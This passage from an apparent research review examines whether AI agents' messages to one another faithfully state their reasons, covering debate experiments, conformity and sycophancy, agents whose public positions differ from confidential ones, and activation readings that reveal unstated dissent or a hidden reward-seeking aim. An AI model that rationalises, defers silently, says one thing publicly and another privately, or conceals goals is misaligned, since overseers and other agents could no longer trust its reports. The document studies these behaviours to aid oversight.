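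Training could also discourage misleading messages. If developers rewarded a whole team of agents for completing a task, messages that misled the receiver into a bad decision would lower the reward. A false reason attached to a good decision would not, so this reward would favour useful messages more than faithful ones. On balance, training makes unfaithfulness more likely where the real reason looks worse than another reason the agent could give. Nobody has measured how often handoff messages meet that condition.

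### A message can be a cause without being an explanation

A message does not become less faithful just because another agent will act on it. The same words are equally faithful in an archive and in an orchestrator's prompt. An agent might adapt its reasons to persuade the receiver, but only if its instructions or training encouraged it to.

Messages between agents play a different role. If the receiver sees nothing else of the sender's work, that work can influence it only through the message. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the message as an after-the-fact story, because even a poor explanation of the sender's actions can affect what the receiver does next. This is the best reply to the argument that the findings carry over, and it can be stated precisely using information theory.

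Let *S* be the sender's state when it writes (its instructions, the files it has read, its trace and its activations), *M* the message, and *A* the receiver's action. If *S* can affect *A* only through *M*, and nothing else connects them, the three form a chain:

*S* → *M* → *A*.

Mutual information, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if *X* settles the result of a fair coin toss. The data-processing inequality states that in a chain,

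*I*(*S*;*A*) ≤ min(*I*(*S*;*M*), *I*(*M*;*A*)).

The sender's state cannot tell an observer more about the receiver's action than it tells about the message, or more than the message tells about the action. The proof splits the information that *S* and *M* together give about *A* in two ways:

*I*(*M*;*A*) + *I*(*S*;*A* | *M*) = *I*(*S*;*A*) + *I*(*M*;*A* | *S*).

The bar means "given". In a chain, *S* adds nothing about *A* once *M* is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so *I*(*S*;*A*) is at most *I*(*M*;*A*). The same argument with *S* and *A* swapped shows that *I*(*S*;*A*) is also at most *I*(*S*;*M*).

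Suppose a coin toss decides whether the purchasing subagent's prompt contains the line "favour supplier A", and let *S* be the presence or absence of that line. With the line, the subagent always sends "A, because of its warranty". Without it, the subagent sends that message half the time and "B, because of its price" the other half. Neither message mentions the line, but the message sent carries about 0.31 bits of information about it. The line affects the orchestrator's orders only through this message, so the orders can't carry more information about the line than the message does. They carry exactly as much if the orchestrator always follows the recommendation.

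This helps somebody trying to control the system, because blocking or changing the message stops the instruction from affecting the order, even if nobody knows that the instruction exists. It helps little with understanding the subagent, since mutual information measures a statistical connection and not whether a reader could recognise the cause.

A message can cause an agent's answer without explaining anything to a human observer. The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) are an extreme case, since they exchange vectors (lists of numbers) that no person can read. On a synthetic task, the right message raised the receiver's accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message taken from another example left it at 9.3%. When the researchers changed the fact held by the sender, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of examples.

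Tran and Kiela (2026) use the same inequality for a different purpose in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They compare how well a message and the full context behind it guide a reader to the correct answer. Since the message is made from the context, an ideal reader of the context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the message. In their experiments, single agents generally matched or beat teams with the same total reasoning budget, except at the smallest budget. However, real models are not ideal readers and can handle long contexts badly. *PACE* (2026) adds that splitting the work can escape the limit when a task needs separate contexts or tools running in parallel. The bound on the receiver's action depends on the chain, but it does not depend on ideal reading, because *A* is whatever the receiver actually does.

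### Routes around the message

Agents often share more than a message. Suppose the subagent saves a spreadsheet that ranks the suppliers, and the orchestrator opens it. The subagent's state can now affect the order through the spreadsheet as well as the message, so someone who reads only the message will miss part of its influence. Counting the spreadsheet as part of *M* fixes this.

A different problem arises when both agents read the same material. If the line about supplier A is in a project file that both load, the orchestrator may choose A whatever the subagent writes. Even if the subagent sent only "Done", which carries no information about the line, its state would predict the order perfectly. The inequality fails here because the shared file connects *S* and *A* directly. An observer who saw the two agents agree might wrongly conclude that the message influenced the orchestrator.

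A stated reason can be redundant in the same way when both agents have the same evidence. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a verifying agent the source documents and a proposed answer, with or without the first agent's rationale. The original rationale raised the accuracy of the verifier's final answers from 51.5% to 52.0% on one set of questions and lowered it by one percentage point on two others. The verifier could find most of what it needed without the rationale.

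Copies of one model can also reach the same conclusion separately, since they tend to respond to the same task in similar ways. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, note that keeping agents apart while they work does not make their errors independent. They therefore included a control in which the receiver reconsidered its answer without any message. In this control, Qwen3-4B corrected 7% to 14% of its wrong answers on the four main sets of questions. Without the control, the researchers would have credited those corrections to the sender.

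The inequality can be repaired by holding the shared material fixed. Let *Z* stand for everything the agents have in common, including the task, the files, the instructions and the model. If the message is the only remaining link, then

*I*(*S*;*A* | *Z*) ≤ min(*I*(*S*;*M* | *Z*), *I*(*M*;*A* | *Z*)).

The question is how much the sender's private context affects the receiver, beyond the effect of the context they already share. An experiment to test this would change the subagent's private instruction and leave the shared files the same.

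### Reflecting the speaker and moving the listener

Researchers faced this problem before agents wrote to one another in English. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues studied small neural networks that had to develop their own signals. They distinguished positive signalling, where a message is statistically related to what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiver's beliefs or behaviour.

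Researchers trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' choices. Both agents could see the rewards, which changed every round. Before choosing, each agent sent a symbol with no fixed meaning. The researchers measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In games with eight options, this was 0.541, compared with 0.016 for random messages, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans.

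The messages had almost no effect on the receivers' behaviour. When the researchers changed only the message, the receiver's behaviour stayed practically unchanged in 89.3% of the two-option games and 99.9% of the eight-option games. They also trained agents whose messages they replaced with random symbols before delivery. The original messages still matched the senders' actions about as well as before, even though no receiver had seen them.

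Each agent's message was related to its action as a by-product of using the same internal layers to choose both. With separate networks, the figure for eight options fell to 0.020. The receivers had little use for the messages anyway, because they could already predict the other agent's choice from the visible rewards.

These rates are not evidence about language models, which start with a shared language and already respond to text. The distinction between signalling and listening does carry over. Whether a stated reason is faithful is a question about the speaker, but faithfulness is a stricter test than signalling. A subagent that writes "A, because of its warranty" tells the orchestrator exactly which supplier it chose, but may still name the wrong cause. Whether the reason affects the order is a question about the listener. Definitions of listening also vary. *Emergent Language* (2024),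 a survey, counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then rejects it, so an orchestrator that weighed the warranty argument and bought from B would still qualify.

Even if a message reflects something about its sender and changes what the receiver does, the part that reflects the sender may not be the part that affects the receiver. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) warns that a message can influence a receiver without the receiver using the information specific to its sender. Comparing behaviour with and without a message shows that the message matters, but not which part of it matters. Suppose the quotes alone determine which supplier the subagent picks, while a hidden instruction changes only the reason it gives. If the orchestrator reads the supplier's name, ignores the reason and places the order, the message reflects the instruction and determines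 the order, but the instruction has no effect on which laptops the company buys.

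## Whether the decision comes before the stated reason

An experimenter can make an agent answer before it starts writing its reasons, to test whether it has already settled on a result. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with agents that had just read one another's messages.

### Stopping an agent before it writes

Three copies of one model took part in a multi-agent debate. Each agent first answered a question alone. In each of three later rounds, every agent received the question, its own previous response and the other two agents' responses, then wrote some reasoning and a final answer for the others to read. These responses are real messages between agents, but the agents were peers discussing one question, not an orchestrator and subagents dividing up work. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral and policy choices, and requests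 that a model might have to refuse.

The researchers took the responses in which an agent changed its answer. They deleted everything the agent had written in that round, added the words that introduce a final answer, and recorded which option the model then rated most likely. If that option matched the answer the agent later gave, the model already favored the new answer before it wrote any reasoning. The method needs a fixed list of options, so they left out questions with numerical answers.

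Agents also change their answers when nobody has contradicted them, so in the reflection control, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing the other agents' responses.

| Model | Forced answer matched, after reading peers | Forced answer matched, reconsidering alone | Average gap on the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
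| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

The last column covers only questions on which agents changed their answers in both conditions, in case debate had led them to change their answers on different questions. The gap favoured debate on 87% of these questions for Qwen and 86% for Gemma, but only 64% for Llama. Even when the researchers left all of the agent's reasoning in place, the forced answer matched the written one only 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and condition, so the method's ceiling is below 100%.

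Batra and colleagues conclude that in many rounds the agent has already decided when it finishes reading, and that its reasoning then elaborates that decision. They tested only three small models, and the result is clearly weaker for Llama.

### What the controls rule out

The researchers ran two more controls, both on Qwen. In the filler control, they replaced the agent's reasoning with a neutral sentence about working carefully, repeated to the same length, to test whether the forced answer depended on how much text separated it from the peers' messages. The match rate was 62.9% when the agent had read its peers' messages and 15.6% when it worked alone, so the amount of text does not explain the gap.

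The other control inserted reasoning that the same model had written for a different question in the same subject area. This cut the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6. The researchers take this to mean that text that only looks like reasoning does not preserve the effect. The two rates behind the gap are harder to interpret. The match rate after reading peers fell from 65.4% to 52.6%, while the rate for agents reconsidering alone rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. About two-thirds of the narrowing therefore came from agents that had not read any peers.

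A likely explanation is that most of the questions seem to have only two options, such as yes or no. An agent that changes its answer on such a question must move to the other option, so a random forced answer would match about half the time. With another question's reasoning inserted, both rates were close to half. The irrelevant text may have made the forced answers close to random in both conditions. That would show that later text can change an early answer, but it would be little evidence of what happened while the agent read.

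For the same reason, the evidence is the difference between the debate and reflection figures, rather than either figure alone. Gemma's 48.5% in debate is about what random answers would give on two-option questions, and it means that roughly half of the Gemma agents that changed their answers did so only after they began to write. But it is still far above the 12.6% in reflection, where agents reconsider alone.

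In the reflection control, an agent reconsiders alone, without the other agents' answers or arguments, so only its own writing or chance can change its answer. An agent in a debate reads both before it starts writing. The gap between the two conditions shows that this material took effect during reading, but it doesn't separate the effect of the answers from that of the arguments.

### Early answers can have honest reasons

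Suppose a second purchasing agent has chosen supplier B for its price. It then reads the first agent's message, "A, because its warranty covers the third year, when most laptops fail." If an experimenter makes the second agent answer before it writes a reason, it says A. If allowed to continue, it writes "A, because the warranty covers the third year." The agent stated this reason after switching, but the reason is faithful if the argument about the third year caused the switch. If the agent would have switched on reading only "A", the same sentence is a rationalisation. The truncation experiment gives the same result in both cases.

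Batra and colleagues have some evidence for the innocent explanation. The peers' reasoning changed the receiving agent's answer more than their answers alone did, even before the agent wrote anything. Many agents may therefore have been persuaded as they read, since a model can weigh an argument without writing out its own reasoning.

An early answer can also change. An agent that favours A before writing might return to B if it finds a mistake while writing out its reasoning, so the writing can still serve as a check. Measuring how often this happens would require looking at agents that leaned towards a peer's answer after reading it but ended up keeping their own. Batra and colleagues forced early answers from a sample of agents that kept their answers, and 97% to 99% of the early answers matched their final ones. But that sample includes agents whose peers had agreed with them all along,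 so it cannot show how often writing leads an agent to reject a bad argument that had swayed it.

### Persuasion and deference

The obvious counterfactual test is to show an agent its peers' answers without their reasons. Hao, Wu and colleagues did this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), using five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on difficult multiple-choice questions. The agents first answered alone. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again in three separate runs, each starting from that agent's first answer. In one run it reconsidered alone, in another it saw only its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasons.

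This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. In 1,923 of them (37%), the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, so the researchers set these aside before attributing any changes to the peers. In 960 of the remaining 3,277, the agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without reasons. In another 487, it changed its answer only when it also saw their reasons.

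| When the agent changed its answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| On seeing bare answers, but not alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on seeing reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

About two-thirds of the changes that this method links to peers therefore needed no argument. An agent in the group of 960 might still weigh its peers' reasons when it gets them, but it would have switched to the same answer without them, even if it wrote that a particular argument had convinced it.

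It can be sensible for an agent to follow its peers' answers even when they come without explanations. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between informational conformity, where people follow others because others may know better, and normative conformity, where they do so to be accepted or avoid conflict. An unexplained answer is still evidence, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment such answers corrected slightly more mistakes than they caused. But the stated reason for a sensible switch can be unfaithful. For example, an agent might change its answer to A because three peers chose A, and then write only about warranties.

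The 487 cases look more like persuasion, although agents moved from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Some agents may also have responded to the appearance of an argument. In a follow-up, Hao and colleagues showed models a fixed wrong answer from one peer, in 500 cases built from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when it came alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2% of the time. Generic text therefore made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely. Both models adopted it most often with the plausible argument, but that version was also the longest.

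Hao and colleagues say that their categories describe patterns of response. Each agent answered only once in each condition, and GPT-4o does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. When they asked it another set of questions three times each, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. Some agents must therefore have been put in the wrong group by chance. The share of agents that changed their answers when reconsidering alone also ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so the sizes of the groups depend heavily on the model.

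Another way to separate the two is to measure how sure a model was before anyone disagreed with it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each. If *p*(*a*) is the share of runs in which the model chose option *a*, its uncertainty is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and one bit if it splits evenly between two. A simulated user then suggested a different option, which was always wrong.

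On economics questions, the models switched answers 10.1% of the time on average when their entropy was zero and 37.6% when it was above zero. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. Much apparent flattery may therefore come from models that had no firm view to begin with. On medical diagnosis the difference was smaller (29.0% against 39.6%), and the models often gave up their answers even when their entropy was zero. Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with a user for no reason connected to the question. The pressure came from users, and models may respond differently to other agents. Still, measuring a debating agent's entropy in the same way would help identify the switches least likely to reflect reasonable doubt.

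### Whether the agent writes down what moved it

An agent that has been honestly persuaded gives a faithful reason only if it states the argument that persuaded it. Batra and colleagues counted how often agents referred to their peers in longer debates of twelve rounds. The rate stayed at about a fifth of responses for Qwen but rose from 39% to 60% for Llama. Most of Qwen's responses thus presented the answer as the agent's own work, which may often have been accurate because the count includes agents that kept their answers and had nobody to credit.

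If persuaded agents repeated the arguments they had read, agents that agree should give more similar reasons after a debate. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a test of this on two sets of medical questions, using a standard score for similarity of meaning in which 1 is a perfect match. Among agents that gave the same answer, reasoning became less similar after the debate, with the score falling from 0.801 to 0.787 on one set and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the other. This is only mild evidence against simple repetition, because the drop is small, the comparison includes agents that had agreed from the start, and the second measurement leaves out about 15% of questions because the agents reached no majority on them. An agent could also adopt an argument but reword it.

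Wang and Yang also tried a stricter format, in which each agent had to name a medical fact behind every claim and say whether it agreed with specific claims by other agents. With this format, similarity rose during the debate, from 0.835 to 0.912 on the first set. A format like this makes it easier to trace how other agents influenced an agent's answer, but an agent that must cite another's claim may cite one that made no difference to its answer.

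Models do sometimes seem to defer to others without saying so in their written reasons. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a hint test on six models, where the hint was a remark that a user or a Stanford professor favoured a different answer. Reasoning before answering usually made the models more resistant. On questions that Qwen-2.5-7B had originally answered correctly, the professor's remark changed its answer 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first raised the rate from 16% to 25%. If reasoning changes how often a model gives in, the model cannot always have decided before writing.

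When a model reasoned about a question with a correct answer and still gave in to the professor, the most common fault in its text was a conclusion that named the professor's option although the reasoning supported a different one or none. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the professor's answer. On questions of opinion, models that gave in mostly listed the advantages of the professor's option and ignored the drawbacks. A careful receiver could notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, but one-sidedness is harder to spot.

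Feng and colleagues also used three models' internal states to estimate which answer each model favoured at ten points in its text. In some texts, the model began by favouring its original answer and drifted towards the professor's as it wrote. This suggests that a model can start to defer while writing as well as beforehand. However, the researchers had sorted the texts by the answer they ended on, so some drift towards that answer was to be expected.

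### When the reasons come first

An agent can also write its reasons first and then make a decision that doesn't follow from them. Wang's poker agents, which wrote down their estimates and their rule before deciding, sometimes did this. In the hand where Claude Haiku 4.5 called although its rule required a raise, it had put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule was to raise whenever the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than five points, so it clearly applied. Most of the other violations were also clear. In the decisions that broke the stated rule, Haiku's estimate was on average 19 points above the level at which it should have raised.

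Apart from these contradictions, 38% of Haiku's classifiable errors came from poor estimates of its chance of winning, and 29% were close calls. The contradictions were almost always on the cautious side, even when Haiku was told to apply the rule mechanically (96%). A model that was simply bad at comparing numbers would have broken the rule in both directions, so a bias towards caution that is not part of the rule seems to have influenced the decision. Wang did not stop the agents early, so it is unknown whether this bias was present before they wrote their estimates or arose afterwards.

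Stated decisions also closely matched moves for the third model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a mismatch of 1.8%. Matching them was easy because the agent gave its decision and its move in the same response and only had to copy one into the other. A purchasing subagent, by contrast, might announce a choice and place the order many steps later, after reading more files.

Wang also put the rule in the prompt without asking the models to show their working. None of the three models came reliably closer to the move that a simple calculation recommended. Haiku made that move in 54.6% of decisions when it had the rule, and in 61.0% when it was told only to think step by step. An orchestrator that gives its subagent a rule for choosing suppliers therefore cannot assume that the subagent used the rule to make the purchase, even if its message quotes the rule correctly.

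## What the sender holds privately but does not say

Agents sometimes take one position in front of another agent and a different one when their prompt describes the answer as confidential. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and what causes it.

### Public and confidential answers

Two agents running on the same model discussed whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The researchers gave them conflicting roles, such as a senior academic and a junior researcher, but did not tell them to agree, persuade or win. Each conversation lasted five rounds. On every turn, an agent privately filled in a survey and wrote a statement, then did both again publicly. Only the public statement entered the conversation, so later prompts never contained the private answers.

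In some runs, the researchers added background to one agent's prompt that gave it something to lose by disagreeing openly, such as a major grant application that publishing the manuscript would help. In other runs the added background supported the agent's own position, and in the rest there was none. Ten models, three decisions, five kinds of background and five repeats made 750 conversations.

Without extra background, the agent's public position differed from its confidential one on 2.8% of turns. The rate rose to 39.9% when the background gave the agent something to lose by disagreeing. It was only 0.5% when the background supported the agent's own view, so the added text alone does not explain the rise. Under pressure to agree, the two positions differed on more than 90% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro and on 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

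Some agents explained their actions privately. In the promotion case, one wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence for promotion was insufficient. Anyone who read only its public statements would have counted it as a supporter.

The confidential answer is one more piece of text, written for a different audience, and Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues explicitly do not treat it as the agent's real view. Models learn from a lot of writing in which people say one thing in a meeting and another afterwards, and a promise of confidentiality may simply lead a model to reproduce that pattern. The explanation about the sponsor is also a stated reason for earlier behaviour, so it could be a rationalisation. The comparison between conditions is better evidence. The audience changed the agent's position,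 mainly when open disagreement had negative consequences, even though the agent's role, background and conversation history stayed the same. A public message that defended the position only on its merits would have left out the audience's influence.

### A question with an unspoken link

Researchers can also look for what an agent leaves out by reading its activations, without asking it to write anything more. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) did this with agents that had just dropped a correct answer to join a majority. They looked for what remained of the old answer, whereas the truncation experiment in the previous section tested when an agent settles on its new one.

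Their first attempt failed. They gave agents multiple-choice questions and tried to read which letter an agent favoured as it stated its answer. To test the method, they had a coordinator order the agent to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer, which ensured that the two differed. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Because it missed a difference the researchers had created themselves, it could not show whether other agents were sincere, so they looked instead for an intermediate step towards the answer.

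To complete the statement "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Nobody writes down the link, Spain. The agent first completes the statement alone. Three scripted peers then all say "Rome", which is the right answer to a different question whose link is Italy. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again, and the prompt ends just before the agent's new answer. The researchers check whether the activations at that point still represent Spain.

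The experiment used only facts that the model knew, meaning it could complete each step separately as well as the whole statement. Between 3% and 9% of about 45,600 statements qualified, depending on the model. Only agents that answered correctly on their own then faced the peers. The church example is clear but not typical, because agents from three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals. Most of the cases that count involved people and universities, such as a question that goes from a person to their city of birth and then to its country.

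### The Jacobian lens

At every token, each of a model's layers updates the activations in turn. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the activations from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there. This works badly where the middle layers represent information differently from the last one.

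The Jacobian lens corrects for that difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it by working out how a small change to the numbers in a middle layer affects those in the last layer, at the current token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied prompts. This gives one conversion for each layer, which turns that layer's numbers into the form that the final table takes as input. The researcher then gets a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

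In symbols, let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*, and let *L* be the last layer. The conversion for layer ℓ is

*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂*h*(*L*, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ], with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the last layer changes for a small change in each number in layer ℓ. E stands for the average over prompts and over pairs of tokens. The reading is then

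lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*)),

where *W* is the model's fixed table, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to one without changing their order. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*(ℓ) changes nothing.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the rank of a word *w* depends on a single inner product, ⟨*d*(*w*), *h*⟩, where *d*(*w*) is the word's direction and *h* is the activation. The word ranks high when the activation points strongly in that direction. Researchers can therefore edit an activation as well as read it, by adding a word's direction or replacing one word's direction with another's.

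Gurnee and colleagues tested with such swaps whether models use the links that the lens detects. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in its middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new link 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So on questions like Ni and Zou's, models often use the unspoken word to calculate their answer.

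### What remained after an agent gave in

Ni and Zou chose a band of layers for each model before collecting its test data. In each layer, they scored the original link 1 if it was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and 0 otherwise. They subtracted the score for a control link from an unrelated question, then averaged over layers and agents. A result of 1 would mean that the original link was always in the top 100 and the control never was. A result of 0.22 does not mean that 22% of agents secretly disagreed, because a link can appear in some layers and not in others.

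| Model | Gave in | Original link above control | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Original link above control, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that had given in still clearly represented the original link. The logit lens gave no more than 0.06 on the same cases. Llama's 0.03 is statistically distinguishable from zero but too small to matter. The 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B comes from only 54 agents, because so few gave in.

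Giving in weakened the link in every model. The readings were lower after agents gave in to peers who contradicted them than when peers had agreed with them on the same questions. The lower readings were 89% of the higher ones in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

One possible explanation is that the agent could still see its earlier answer. If "Madrid" is in the transcript, a model might work back to Spain without considering the question again. Ni and Zou therefore replaced the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in now represented the original link in all four models, including Llama. In another version, the agent had not answered before its peers spoke, and the readings ranged from 0.21 to 0.50. The models could evidently compute the link from the question alone while giving an answer that did not fit it.

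Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often agents gave in. Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%, while Llama's fell somewhat. In both versions, the agent had already answered correctly and heard the same peers. Agreement between agents may therefore mean something quite different depending on whether the system shows them their own previous answers.

The activations also contained traces of the peers' position. Agents that gave in represented the link behind the peers' answer at 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.21 in Gemma. The figure was at most 0.03 when one peer merely mentioned the wrong answer and the agent kept its own. The models may associate the wrong answer with the link without having worked out what the peers were assuming, since most of the wrong answers fit many possible links.

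The peers in these tests repeated one sentence word for word, which real agents rarely do. Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate freely. Only Llama's agents abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one often enough to analyze, and just 29 of them did so. Their reading was 0.20, compared with 0.03 with scripted peers, although the two groups differ in other ways.

### A represented premise is not a belief

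Ni and Zou call an agent that gives in but still represents its original link a "silent dissenter", and they say that the dissent is a premise, not a belief. Someone wrongly convinced that the answer was Rome would probably still think of Spain on hearing "Sagrada Familia". Similarly, a purchasing subagent that had good reason to switch from supplier B to supplier A might still represent B's low price as it wrote its message. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens mathematically as an average over outputs the model may go on to produce. A high rank for "Spain" is then a sign that the model is ready to mention Spain, which is weaker than believing that Madrid is the right answer.

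A word can also be present without affecting the task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard, which records a game but doesn't change it. Gurnee and colleagues observed this when they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

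To test for an effect, Ni and Zou added the direction of the original link to the activations of agents that had given in. This made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added an unrelated link. In Gemma the original link did no better than the unrelated one, and in Llama it had no effect, even though adding the original answer directly worked in every model. The two Qwen models could evidently still get from the link to the answer. The result for Gemma and Llama is inconclusive, because adding a single direction at one point may miss the way a model uses the link. Ni and Zou also chose how strongly to add the direction after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6-27B the uncertainty ranges for the two links touch.

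A low reading is even harder to interpret than a high one. In a separate check, a coordinator told every agent what answer to state, regardless of what it believed, and nearly all complied. Nobody had tried to persuade these agents, yet the original link fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. An agent that only has to repeat an answer doesn't need to work out its own. Llama's 0.03 is therefore not evidence that its agents were sincerely convinced.

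The sizes of the readings depend on choices that could reasonably have been different. For Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma, Ni and Zou used the layers in which the link was easy to read when an agent answered alone. On Qwen3.6-27B, that rule selected a single layer near the output, where the older lens worked equally well and the two methods could not be compared. They wrote a second rule that favoured layers where the Jacobian lens had an advantage, and used it for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama. They fixed each choice before running that model's tests, so they could not have picked layers to suit the results. But at the layer the first rule selected, Qwen3.6-27B's reading would have been 0.73 instead of 0.22. The readings also depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the reading is 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for the other three models. A comparison without any cut-off still ranks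 the original link above the control in all four models, so the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size, and the table does not support ranking the models by sincerity.

All four are open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The facts were simple, about places, people and universities. It is unclear how far the result extends to larger models or to judgments such as choosing a supplier.

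The lens averages many Jacobians, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average need not behave like any one of them, so the conversion may be wrong for a particular prompt. The basic method names only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret most readings from roughly the first third of a model's layers. The lens also returns a list of words without the relations between them. A reading of "A", "contract" and "warranty" from the purchasing subagent would not show whether the contract determined its choice or whether it had considered the contract and set it aside.

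Signs of doubt can help show whether an agent believes what it says. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to count words connected with falsity while a model writes about a false statement. These words appeared well above their usual level in an ordinary model, but not in a model trained to accept statements placed inside a special tag. Researchers could take the same count while an agent states the majority's answer. A high count would be stronger evidence than the original link that the agent was only going along with the majority.

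### What a reading adds to a message

If five purchasing subagents all report "A", an orchestrator would normally count five votes for A. A reading of their activations might show that some of them still represent the case for B. That would be a good reason to ask them again separately or check the quotes, but not to overrule them. In their free debates, Ni and Zou also took a vote using the candidate answer that ranked highest in each agent's activations. In the first round after the agents had seen one another's answers, this vote was no more accurate than the stated answers in any model. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 76% for the stated answers.

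*Silent Dissent* also tests the agents' answers, not their reasons. The agents completed a sentence in at most twelve tokens and never explained why they had changed their minds. The readings can therefore cast doubt on their agreement, but there was no explanation to check against the readings.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is more relevant to stated reasons, though it involved only a single model. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then asked again, but wrote the start of the reply themselves, committing the model to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT", in capitals, ranked high in the readings. The model still argued for the assigned option in 88% of cases. Those arguments cannot have been the reason for the choice, because the researchers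 had made it. The readings included a sign of conflict that was missing from the text. A similar sign as an agent wrote "A, because of its warranty" would justify a closer look, but it would not identify what had led the agent to choose A.

A reading can sometimes include words for a hidden factor. The same researchers examined a model that others had trained to seek high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in its training, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings as the model began to answer, and never appeared for a comparison model without the aim. But they appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", where the aim could hardly have changed the answer. If the line "favour supplier A" left a similar mark in the purchasing subagent's activations for every message, an inspector with access to them would learn that there was something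 to investigate. To find out whether the line had determined a particular purchase, the inspector would still need a counterfactual test on either the line or its mark in the activations.

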